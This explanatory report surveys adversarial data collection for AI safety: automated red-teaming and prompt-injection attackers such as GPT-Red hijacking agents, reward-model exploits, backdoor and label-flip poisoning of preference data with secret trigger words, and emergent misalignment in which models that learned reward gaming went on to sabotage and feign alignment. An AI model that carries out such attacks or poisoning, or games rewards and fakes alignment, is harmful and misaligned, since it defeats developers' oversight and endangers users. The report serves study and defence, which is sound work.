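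The number of comparisons is also a poor measure of what the money bought. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller starting set hardly improved its reward model, whereas adding carefully curated pairs did improve it. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models on a human dataset with preferences inferred from votes on Reddit comments, and all three became worse. When they used human comparisons from annotators with clear guidelines, results improved steadily with budget. Any comparison of adversarial and ordinary labellers would need to give both groups equally good instructions, or it could measure the effect of the instructions instead.

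Without a direct experiment, a developer can at least estimate which method finds more failures per dollar. Suppose an adversarial example costs k times as much as an ordinary one and contains the failure s times as often. Adversarial collection then finds more failures per dollar when s is greater than k.

Adversarial collection doesn't pass this test in question answering, because ordinary workers found failures nearly as often and for less money. Before any new training, RoBERTa gave an inexact or wrong answer to 71% of the sampled adversarial questions and 67% of the ordinary ones, so s was about 1.06. Workers earned $0.19 per adversarial question and $0.15 per ordinary one, so k was about 1.27.

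For rare harmful replies, s can be much larger. If a failure occurs in one ordinary reply out of 10,000 and an attacker can provoke it once in 100 attempts, s is 100. Adversarial collection would then be cheaper per failure even if each attempt cost 50 times as much as an ordinary example. This is the strongest reason to expect a better result for safety than Kaushik and colleagues found for question answering. But the calculation covers only the cost of finding failures, and a model may learn little from them, as Redwood's classifier seems to have done.

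A direct experiment would not be very expensive. Researchers could randomly assign labellers to ordinary or adversarial work, spend the same amount on each group, and train one policy on each dataset. New attackers would try to break both policies without knowing which was which, and a separate test on ordinary requests would measure any over-refusal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attackers' success rate from 10% to 7%, the researchers would need about 1,350 independent attempts per policy. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers cost $1.50 per attempt, and at that rate the attempts would cost about $2,000 per policy. The researchers would need more attempts in practice because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other, but the test would probably still cost less than Kaushik and colleagues' study did.

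## Models in place of human adversaries

Much of the cost of adversarial collection is paying people for their time, so developers have tried giving the work to language models. Models can now provoke bad outputs, pick the worse of two replies and write flawed answers, but the published systems still rely on people for examples, rules or checks.

### Generating attacks

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to attack another. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher generated the questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier marked the offensive answers. The method still relied on human labelling, because the classifier was trained on conversations that Xu and colleagues' labellers had marked.

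The classifier flagged 18,444 replies to half a million generated questions as offensive, a rate of 3.7%. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the inoffensive replies, nearly 5,000 of those flags would be false alarms. Perez and colleagues therefore recommend that people or other classifiers confirm what an unreliable classifier flags. This check can't catch offensive replies that the classifier missed, because it covers only flagged replies.

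Most of the generated questions were small talk. Only 2.3% were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of the opening questions that Xu and colleagues' labellers wrote, so the two methods tended to find different failures. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, 37 appeared nowhere in the labellers' data. Some of that difference is probably because the labellers produced far less text. The researchers also didn't count how many of the failures found by the labellers were missed by the generated questions.

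Perez and colleagues then trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, using the classifier's score as the reward and penalising the model for drifting from its starting point. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of its questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", much as Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers had reused templates. With the strongest penalty tested, the model's questions were about as varied and effective as the labellers'.

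Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) write in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that earlier automated methods usually produced either varied attacks or effective ones, but rarely both. In their method, a language model listed many different goals, and an attacker model then learned to reach each one, with extra reward for attacks unlike its earlier ones. The attacks stayed effective and were considerably more varied than those of earlier general methods.

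By 2026 OpenAI was training its strongest models to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI developed from GPT-5.5, mainly for prompt injection, which means inserting instructions that override those of the user or developer. OpenAI trained it alongside many defending models, rewarding the attacker for causing a valid failure and the defenders for resisting and still finishing their tasks, so both sides kept facing harder opponents. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied.

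OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the new model fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in an ordinary message to the model. It resisted only about 50% to 89% of attacks in tests where OpenAI had kept the strongest attacks, or whole kinds of task, out of its training. Those tests used attacks that had worked before, so they were harder as well as less familiar. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set written by people. This suggests that training on a model's attacks can protect against human ones, but the people wrote their attacks against older models and had no chance to adapt them.

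Developers still use human attackers alongside automated ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists new rounds of automated red-teaming, attempts by staff and outsiders to get past the model's safety training, and test requests taken from human red-teaming. Anthropic's system card of June 2026 covers external red-teaming, a live bug bounty (which pays outsiders for attacks that work) and an automated audit of the model's behaviour.

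### Judging replies by written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model do the selecting. Working at Anthropic, they kept 42,496 red-team prompts that people had written and added 140,335 that a model had generated from examples. People still supplied the helpfulness comparisons, but a model made all the harmlessness comparisons, guided by 16 written principles. The procedure had five steps:

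1. A model trained only to be helpful answered each red-team prompt, often harmfully.
2. The same model criticised its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. The researchers repeated this to get four successive revisions.
3. They trained a fresh language model to imitate the revised answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.
4. That model wrote two replies to each red-team prompt. A judge model received both replies and a principle, and estimated which reply fitted the principle better.
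5. The researchers trained a reward model on the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons, then used it for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

A crowdworker's choice says only which reply won, but the judge gives each option a probability. If q is its probability that A is better, the loss for the comparison becomes

loss = −q × log P(A preferred to B) − (1 − q) × log P(B preferred to A)

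The loss is lowest when the reward model's probability matches the judge's probability, q, which requires a score gap of log(q / (1 − q)). For a q of 0.7, the gap is 0.85. If the label records only which reply was chosen, q is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so close calls push the scores apart as hard as clear ones. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned more extreme replies. Limiting q to between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the ideal gap at 0.41, gave better results.

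The trained policy was "virtually never evasive" and usually explained its objections to a harmful request. Crowdworkers also found it less harmful than equally helpful policies trained on human harmlessness labels.

But the experiment changed more than the source of the labels. The earlier crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply, with no reason to favour a thoughtful refusal over a bare one. Under one of its principles, the judge instead chose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. In the final tests, the researchers also told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which the people who labelled the older training data were never told to do. The experiment therefore shows that written principles can produce a policy that isn't evasive, but not that a model applies such principles better than people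 would.

With too much training, some policies responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. A developer who changes a principle can have the model relabel everything, but changing human labellers' instructions means paying for new comparisons.

### Writing answers that fool a reward model

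Contractors who planted bugs to train CriticGPT knew the answers were wrong, but an answer written by a model isn't guaranteed to be wrong. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses one reward model to check another. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write replies that the target reward model scores highly and the checking model scores very low.

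Both sets of scores are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The policy's reward for a reply is

- target score − λ × checking score, if the target scores the reply above its average for ordinary replies to that prompt
- target score − C, if it doesn't

The constant C is large enough that the second case always gets a lower reward. The researchers tried values of λ between 8 and 12. With λ at 10, a reply that the target scores at 1 and the checking model at −2 gets a reward of 21, while a reply that both score at 1 gets −9. The large λ matters because two reward models can give different scores even to a good reply. With equal weights on the two scores, the share of attacks that passed a strict test fell from 93% to 16%.

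Bukharin and colleagues kept only replies on which the disagreement was more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary replies. They justified this with a simulation that used a stronger reward model in place of human preferences. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary replies (−0.05), but on Adv-RM's replies the correlation was −0.70, so strong disagreement there was a fairly good sign of a bad reply.

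The researchers paired each reply that passed with an ordinary reply that the target scored above average, and treated the ordinary reply as the preferred one. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original human data, trained a new reward model and attacked that model too. After two rounds the attack stopped working.

To check the labels, they attacked three leading reward models and had four people compare the replies, using about 50 pairs per model:

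| Target reward model | Kind of bad reply it scored highly | Pairs in which people agreed the reply was worse |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeats the prompt | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Has nonsense in the middle of a long text | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Has no punctuation | 79% |

The checking model was a good but imperfect substitute for a human label. For the last reward model, people did not confirm the checking model's verdict in about a fifth of the pairs.

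A labeller trying to fool a grader probably wouldn't think of leaving out punctuation, which any reader would notice. Such faults still matter because RLHF can make them common.

The new reward models made later RLHF more stable. With real preference data, policies kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with standard reward models. In the simulation, however, the best policy reached during training was only slightly better, so a developer who already stops training at the right moment would gain little. Accuracy on the RewardBench test hardly changed, at 84.0% against 83.3%. The procedure used about three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the attacks.

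### People who build the attackers

In another arrangement, people design a system that carries out the attacks. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that Amazon ran for ten university teams. Five teams built systems that tried to get insecure code, malicious code or help with cyberattacks from a coding model, and five built defences for that model. In each of four tournaments, every attacker held 200 conversations of up to five exchanges with every defender. The organisers had 19,683 conversations after discarding incomplete ones.

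The scoring discouraged both repetitive attacks and over-refusal. Amazon multiplied an attacker's success rate by a measure of how varied its successful attacks were. It multiplied a defender's success rate by the fourth power of the fraction of its usefulness that the defender kept, measured on harmless tasks. A defender that kept 90% of its usefulness therefore lost about a third of its score (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

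People still did much of the judging. A program checked the code for known vulnerabilities, and if it found none, three people with cybersecurity experience decided whether the defender had complied with a malicious request. Among 3,900 conversations with reported votes, a majority saw a successful attack in 593, but all three agreed on only 224 of those. Agreement beyond chance was 0.39, lower than among Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers, although the task was different.

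Goyal and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small public model, on parts of the data. The share of its code rated secure on one benchmark rose from 72.6% to 86.0%, and its refusals of malicious requests on another rose from 57.1% to 73.9%. They trained only on conversations where the defender behaved well, so the gains came from good replies to difficult prompts, not from the failures the contest had collected. They compared the result only with the original model, so it is unclear whether the same number of human-written conversations would have worked as well.

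### How people and models compare

GPT-Red has shown the most striking advantage over people so far. OpenAI tested it on scenarios from the contest in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. Some of that advantage came from practice on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had a single try, and much better when it could test its attacks on GPT-5.1 and revise them.

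Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe the results as average success rates. If the human figure is an average over individual attacks, it understates what the contestants found together, because one successful attack is enough to expose a weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues still considered people the most effective attackers, and the more than 500 people in their contest collectively succeeded in every scenario.

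*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) also favours automation, using a larger set of records covering 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 security challenges. People who used some automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, against 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Automation may not explain the whole gap, because it included people running their own scripts, and those who wrote scripts may have been more skilled or more persistent. The researchers also classed any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, which made persistent people more likely to be counted as using automation. On some challenges that needed creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand did so about five times faster than those who succeeded with automation.

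Each additional attempt by a person costs roughly the same, while an attacker model is expensive to train but cheap to run. OpenAI used about as much computing on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. If training an attacker costs F, and finding one failure costs h with people and m with the attacker, the attacker becomes cheaper after F / (h − m) failures. Suppose F is $1 million and m is $1. Ganguli and colleagues' estimate of their full costs implies an h of $44 per success, so the attacker would become cheaper after about 23,000 failures. Few evaluations need that many, but a training set might.

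The evidence favours combining sources of attacks. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes an automated system that chooses from a library of attacks. It succeeded 75% of the time with only human-made attacks and 78% with only machine-proposed ones. With both, it succeeded either 82% or 86% of the time; the paper gives both figures. In Adversarial Arena, conversations from different attacking teams differed only about a tenth more than those from the same team, on the researchers' measure (0.321 against 0.290). Using several attackers may therefore add less variety than one would expect. The teams also drifted towards eliciting insecure code, which was an easier goal.

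Automated attacks can be unrealistic if the attacker changes things that no outsider could. GPT-Red received no reward for an attack that broke the rules on what it could change, and programs and language models enforced those rules. OpenAI also tried it on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against the real system, including cancelling another customer's order. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues say that GPT-Red is not universally better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. It has also had less training in getting models to produce forbidden content, so its success at hijacking agents is weak evidence that it could replace the labellers who provoke harmful replies.

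Models can also make the same mistakes as the systems that judge them. In Adv-RM's simulation, the target and checking reward models were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in the random order of the data. If the labels had favoured confident errors over honest admissions of ignorance, both models would probably have learned the same preference, and comparing their scores would not have revealed the mistake. A checking model trained on different data would help only where its errors differed from the target's.

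An outside human judge can catch some shared errors, but not all. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used automated judges to decide whether its attacks had worked. The researchers would have preferred human evaluation, but for some goals, evaluators would have needed specialist knowledge to tell whether a reply was really harmful.

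## How harmful-output data can be misused, poisoned or teach the wrong lesson

Adversarial collection leaves a developer with thousands of harmful replies, whether people or models do the attacking. These replies serve as safety data only because of their labels, which anyone who obtains the data can reverse.

### Reversing the labels

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores. If r is the reward model that best fits the original labels, −r therefore fits equally well when the winner and loser of every comparison are swapped. Anyone who has a dataset for training a policy to avoid harm can use it to train a harmful policy instead, with no new labelling.

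Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested how far the effects of a small set of reversed preference labels spread in a reward model. They fine-tuned Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which they describe as state-of-the-art, on 1,000 pairs of sound and harmful advice, with the harmful reply marked as preferred. A language model wrote the pairs, all in a single field, either medicine or finance. The researchers then tested the reward model on 799 new pairs from a different language model, covering eight fields such as law, home safety and relationships.

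The original reward model never scored the harmful reply higher. It did so in 88% of pairs after the medical training and in 98% after the financial training. A control model trained on 1,000 pairs of sound medical replies, with the politer one preferred, scored the harmful reply higher in 9.5% of pairs. Most of the increase therefore came from the reversed labels, and a smaller part came from narrow training itself.

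People routinely download open reward models, and a standard benchmark would barely reveal such a change. The altered models lost only about five points on RewardBench 2 and still beat an unaltered reward model from the same series. A few dozen pairs of sound and harmful advice would expose the problem, but only if they covered suitable topics. On questions about historical figures, for example, even the model trained on financial data scored the harmful reply higher in only 3% of pairs.

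### Anthropic's decision to publish

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic knew that others could use their red-team data to train harmful models, but published it anyway in August 2022. They mention GPT-4chan, a model that an independent researcher had trained two months earlier on posts from a toxic message board. That example shows that the danger is real, but also that people can build an offensive model without Anthropic's data.

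Their main argument for release was that other researchers could use the data to build safety classifiers and study attacks, and that few could afford to collect it themselves. They also wanted to make it normal to share red-teaming results, and Xu and colleagues had already set a precedent by releasing their adversarial conversations. Against release, they listed harm to readers, bad publicity from selected examples, and the chance that the attacks would reveal weaknesses in deployed systems. They consulted academics and representatives of three companies that were deploying language models, who generally favoured release. They still regretted having decided "in a vacuum" and called for a neutral forum to discuss such decisions.

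Before publishing the dataset, the researchers removed conversations that appeared to contain personal information. Workers had made 916 attacks aimed at extracting it, and an automatic filter searched for details such as addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers. The model had invented some of these details, but others were hard to check, so the researchers removed every match. They kept the offensive content because collecting it was the point of the dataset. They state in the accompanying documentation that nobody should use the data to make models more harmful, but they can't stop anyone who has downloaded the files from doing so.

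Anthropic also withheld the reward model that scored replies for harmlessness. This gives limited protection, because the comparisons used to train such a model are public. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) trained their own reward model on them and reached 73% accuracy, which they describe as on a par with the best results for this dataset.

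There seems to be no survey of how many later developers release such data. Some do. PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, is openly available and had about 330,000 comparisons at the time of a 2023 experiment. Ganguli and colleagues thought most organisations had strong reasons not to share, because the data is offensive and can embarrass the developer.

There is less reason to withhold ordinary offensive transcripts now than in 2022, because a language model can write harmful pairs on request, as one did for Puri and Prakash. The case for withholding attacks that still work on deployed systems is stronger, because publishing them could help an attacker immediately. Releasing data has also clearly helped researchers study sabotage. Rando and Tramèr, who couldn't have afforded to collect their own human feedback, did so by altering Anthropic's public files, as did several other groups.

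### When honest work looks like sabotage

A developer can also reverse labels by accident if a later copy of the file no longer shows whether workers were picking the better or the worse reply. In Anthropic's public dataset, this mistake would reverse more than a quarter of the comparisons. Testing on a held-out part of the same file wouldn't reveal it, because those labels would be reversed too. Storing the question workers were asked with each of their answers prevents the mistake, and checking a few comparisons with obvious answers can detect it.

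Deliberate sabotage is harder to spot in adversarial work than in ordinary collection, because repeatedly asking a model for harmful instructions would make an ordinary labeller stand out but is part of a red-teamer's job. A malicious red-teamer may also have more control. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic saboteur can change only the preference label. That fits ordinary ranking work, but Bai and colleagues' workers also wrote the prompts.

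Rando and Tramèr simulated a malicious worker who could both write prompts and choose the better reply. They added a secret word to some of the harmful prompts and marked the more harmful reply as the better one. The aim was to create a backdoor, so that the model would behave safely until someone used the secret word. Corrupting 0.5% of the harmlessness comparisons, or about 212, reduced the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the word from 75% to 44%. Its accuracy on normal prompts stayed about the same even with 10% corrupted.

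Changing the policy took more corrupt data. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, the backdoor reliably survived reinforcement learning only when about 5% of the data was corrupt, although less was enough when training ran for longer or the attack covered a single topic. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes new replies and the reward model scores them, so the worker no longer controls the replies or the scores.

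How hard it is to reach 5% depends on how the developer divides the work. In Ganguli and colleagues' study, the 50 or so most active workers each made about 1.6% of the attempts on average. One of them alone could have corrupted the reward model, and three or four together could have reached 5%.

### How much corrupted data changes a model

Policies trained with DPO may be easier to corrupt. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) planted a similar backdoor by corrupting 0.5% of the same data, compared with the 4% to 5% required when comparisons were chosen at random. But they used a model already trained on the clean data to pick the most influential comparisons. A labeller wouldn't have that model, and the best choices differed from model to model. Making a model harmful without a secret word required corrupting far more of the data, and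 corrupting a well-chosen 25% had about the same effect as corrupting a random 50%.

A saboteur may also have a less obviously harmful goal, such as making a model's replies longer, so that they cost more to produce. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF to favour longer replies. The resulting policy wrote longer answers than an uncorrupted one on 73% of prompts. In a cruder version, they flipped labels at random among the pairs in which the longer reply had lost. The share of harmful answers then rose from 7.4% to 13.7%, but a developer who checked only the reward model's accuracy at identifying the safer reply would have missed the rise, because that accuracy stayed at 69.9%.

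In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 22 models. In one test, they altered 3% of Anthropic's dataset so that the preferred replies mentioned a particular brand or political topic whenever the prompt ended with a certain phrase. This requires rewriting replies, so a labeller who writes examples could do it but one who only picks them could not. After DPO training, adding the phrase raised the rate of such mentions by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant model and 82 in the most vulnerable. Without the phrase, most models behaved almost normally.

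Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points for the smallest model and 78 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. In the Yi-1.5 family, however, the larger model was more resistant.

Fu and colleagues also varied the amount of corrupted data between 0.01% and 5%. If f is the share of replies that mention the brand and r is the corrupted share of the data, their fit for one brand in Llama-3-8B is

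log f = 143.37 × r − 7.41

In the researchers' formula, each additional percentage point of corrupted data multiplies the mentions by about four (exp(1.43) ≈ 4.2). The rate is 0.06% with no corruption, 0.07% with 0.1% of the data corrupted, and about 4.5% with 3% corrupted. For very small amounts, this appears to contradict the researchers' conclusion that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model's behaviour. The danger in this case comes from corrupting a few percent of the data, which a small group of prolific workers could still do.

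The simplest protection is to have one person write the prompt and another rank the replies, as Rando and Tramèr suggest in a footnote. A developer could also have a second labeller check each comparison and keep only those they agree on. If two honest labellers are equally reliable and agree 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, each is right about 84% of the time. An honest checker would therefore confirm about 16% of a saboteur's false labels. If a saboteur supplied 1.6% of the labels, all of them false, checking would cut their share of the data to about 0.4%. But the developer would lose more than a quarter of the honest data and pay for twice as many judgements.

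Automatic defences against corrupted comparisons have a mixed record. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that methods that search for unusual training examples did not separate the corrupted comparisons from the rest. In Fu and colleagues' tests, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels was almost as vulnerable as DPO itself. *SAFER* (2025) proposes finding suspect labels by examining a reward model's internal features, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes training methods that tolerate a limited number of deliberately flipped labels.

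### Correct labels for the wrong reason

A model can also learn something harmful when every labeller is honest and every label is correct, because a comparison records which reply the labeller preferred but not why. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) demonstrated this with a rigged policy. When a prompt contained a common phrase, the policy tended to write either a good reply that mentioned AI or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four replies to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst.

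In 41% of the pairs, the preferred reply mentioned AI and the other didn't, while the reverse was true in 0.1%. When people did the same task, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. The judges didn't favour the word itself. When two replies were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time. After RLHF or DPO, the share of replies mentioning AI rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

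Hahm and colleagues obtained similar results with brand promotion, sexist claims and model self-preservation, although in these tests they only selected the highest-scoring of several replies and did not retrain the policy. Existing methods for making RLHF more robust did not remove the bias without also lowering the replies' quality. The researchers deliberately linked quality to bias, so the experiment doesn't show how often such links arise naturally.

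Training did not amplify the bias when good and poor replies were equally likely to show it. Adversarial labellers could help by writing the missing cases, such as a good reply without the bias and a poor reply with it. Vidgen and colleagues' labellers similarly changed a few words to turn hateful text harmless. Writing such cases works only for biases that the developer already suspects. Asking labellers to give the reason for their choice would help find others. Sparrow's raters did this by judging one rule at a time.

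### Imitating narrowly bad outputs

Labelling outputs as bad offers no protection if a model learns to reproduce them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws. The models also became more likely to express anti-human views and give other harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Models trained on similar but secure code did not, and models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes showed either no such effect or a much weaker one.

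Fine-tuning a model on harmful outputs usually makes only some of its answers misaligned. Puri and Prakash fine-tuned two small language models to imitate 1,000 pieces of harmful medical or financial advice, then asked them Betley and colleagues' eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Between 1.2% and 8% of the answers were misaligned, which they describe as comparable to the original result for models trained on insecure code.

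Later studies found that training examples don't have to be harmful to cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some misalignment by training GPT-4.1 to express unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Taylor and colleagues got the same result with examples of gaming a task's scoring, after filtering out anything harmful. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that learned to game its reward during reinforcement learning went on to commit sabotage and pretend to be aligned.

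One explanation is that a model learns a general change in behaviour more easily than a narrow one. According to Puri and Prakash's review, a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues showed that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone if training penalises wider changes. Without that penalty, the general solution fits the data better for the same size of parameter change. Soligo and colleagues had found in 2025 that different kinds of bad training data cause similar internal changes in models, and that blocking the shared change reduces the misbehaviour.

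The original model also matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment varies a good deal between questions, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts which questions will be affected. Changing the learning schedule did not reliably produce a better-aligned model that had learned the task equally well.

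These findings are mostly about models trained to imitate harmful outputs, but adversarial data usually has another use. The buggy answers that contractors wrote for CriticGPT look much like the insecure code in Betley and colleagues' experiment, but the critic was trained to find the bugs. A developer who trained a coding model to reproduce them would create a different risk.

Puri and Prakash's DPO experiment shows that the effect of wrong labels depends on the training method. They trained the same language models on the full pairs, with the harmful advice marked as preferred. After training, the Llama model assigned the harmful reply a higher probability in 67% to 71% of test pairs, up from 25%, but none of 800 answers to the open-ended questions was misaligned. A developer would have needed to check both the probabilities and the answers to detect the change without overestimating its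 effect on what the model wrote.

None of these experiments used bad outputs as correctly labelled rejected replies or to train a classifier. There is less reason to expect broad misalignment from those uses, because training lowers the probability or score of the bad output. Rejected replies can still cause other problems. Razin and colleagues found that DPO made a model refuse fewer unsafe requests.

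Chehbouni and colleagues found that many of the preferred replies in Anthropic's harmlessness data are harmful too. A developer who first trains the policy to imitate the preferred replies therefore teaches it to produce harmful text, even if no labels have been reversed. The experiments on emergent misalignment don't establish whether this mixture causes broad misbehaviour, but a developer doesn't need to settle that question if they filter out or rewrite the harmful replies before the imitation step.

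### Requesting the bad behaviour during training

A developer who has to train on data with an unwanted trait can also give every training example an instruction that asks for the trait, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues call this inoculation prompting.

Their simplest example used maths answers written in all-capitals Spanish. After ordinary training on these answers, GPT-4.1 answered unrelated questions the same way. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

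The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code, reward gaming or unusual tastes gave substantially fewer misaligned answers when the training examples included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". For insecure code, an instruction that described the code's hidden errors also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention the errors did not.

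Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad output less surprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change the model's behaviour in general. As a rough estimate, the usual formula for imitation raises an example's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that example. If the instruction raises p from 5% to 80%, that factor falls from 0.95 to 0.20, or by almost four fifths. The same mechanism would also explain why the educational requests in Betley and colleagues' experiment were protective.

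A separate 2025 paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers and colleagues, reports that the method also reduces flattery, toxicity and reward gaming learned in fine-tuning. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to work better.

Tan and colleagues' method helped against a backdoor in imitation data. Nobody had to identify the corrupted examples or the secret word, but the instruction had to mention that an unusual word would set off the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues did not test the method on corrupted preference comparisons.

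Inoculation limits how far a bad habit spreads, but the model may keep it. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models still wrote insecure code without being asked, so the method is no substitute for removing bad examples that the developer doesn't need. A system prompt (a standing instruction given before a conversation) could also bring back the broader misbehaviour by telling the model that it writes insecure code.

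*Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński and colleagues, examined this weakness in models whose training had led some of them to identify as Hitler. Without inoculation, the models gave misaligned answers 11% of the time. One inoculation prompt reduced this to 2% when there was no system prompt, but the rate rose to 13% with some test prompts. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the models identified as Hitler 90% of the time. With a different inoculation prompt, even an instruction to act as a helpful, honest and harmless model increased misalignment.

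*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that mixing in harmless data, or training on it afterwards, can leave the same hidden weakness. A prompt brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when it put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produced. This similarity was a better predictor than the wording of the prompts.

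A newer variant teaches the model an invented word that marks bad behaviour before the fine-tuning stage. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that every test prompt containing such a cue still increased misalignment, and that even a prompt negating the cue often did. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests an extra training step that teaches the inoculated model to answer as it normally would even when the inoculation prompt is present. Until such a step proves reliable, developers need to test inoculated models with many system prompts, especially ones that resemble the training instruction.

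## What the work costs labellers, and what the law forbids them to produce

Collecting adversarial data can harm labellers as well as the models trained on it. The nearest established job is content moderation, where people review users' posts and decide which ones a platform should remove. Adversarial labellers also read harmful text, but they first have to think of a harm, pretend to be someone who wants it, and keep prompting the model until it complies. They then record what happened and start again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this "interactional labor", and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls the skill it takes an "antagonistic imagination".

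A red-teamer who gets only harmless replies has usually failed and may earn less, whereas a moderator who approves a harmless post has done the job well. Public contests such as Gray Swan's give prizes for attacks that work, and bug bounties pay on the same basis. This gives people a reason to continue a conversation that has begun to upset them, and they aren't paid for time spent on attacks that fail.

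The interface can increase labellers' exposure to harmful text. Bai and colleagues kept the more harmful reply in the conversation, so their workers spent much of their time talking to an assistant that had already given harmful replies.

### Protections in Anthropic's 2022 study

Before they hired anyone, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed people who had managed workers exposed to harmful content at large technology companies. They used the advice in two separate jobs: attacking the models, and reading and rating 1,000 of the resulting conversations.

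| | Attacking the models | Reviewing other people's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 307 from Mechanical Turk, 17 from Upwork | A small group from Upwork |
| Pay | $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations on Mechanical Turk, $20 an hour on Upwork | At least $20 an hour |
| Control over content | Free choice of topic | A preview of each conversation, with the option to skip it |
| Support | Warnings, advice on breaks and limits | Warnings, a shared chat with the researchers, a well-being survey |

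The researchers warned workers about the kinds of content they might see and explained why Anthropic wanted it. They instructed attackers to stay within their own tolerance for risk, and suggested taking walks, having tea with a friend, limiting their hours and alternating with less harmful tasks. In the shared chat, reviewers could ask questions, swap examples and talk about things other than work.

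Mechanical Turk workers could finish at least two sets an hour and so earn at least $15 to $19, when California's minimum wage was $15. Their pay depended on how many sets they finished, not on whether their attacks succeeded. The researchers' advisers had recommended paying for time, because quotas add to the stress of the content. The researchers paid the Upwork workers, including all the reviewers, by time, but not the attackers on Mechanical Turk, who were therefore unpaid while taking the suggested walk after a bad conversation.

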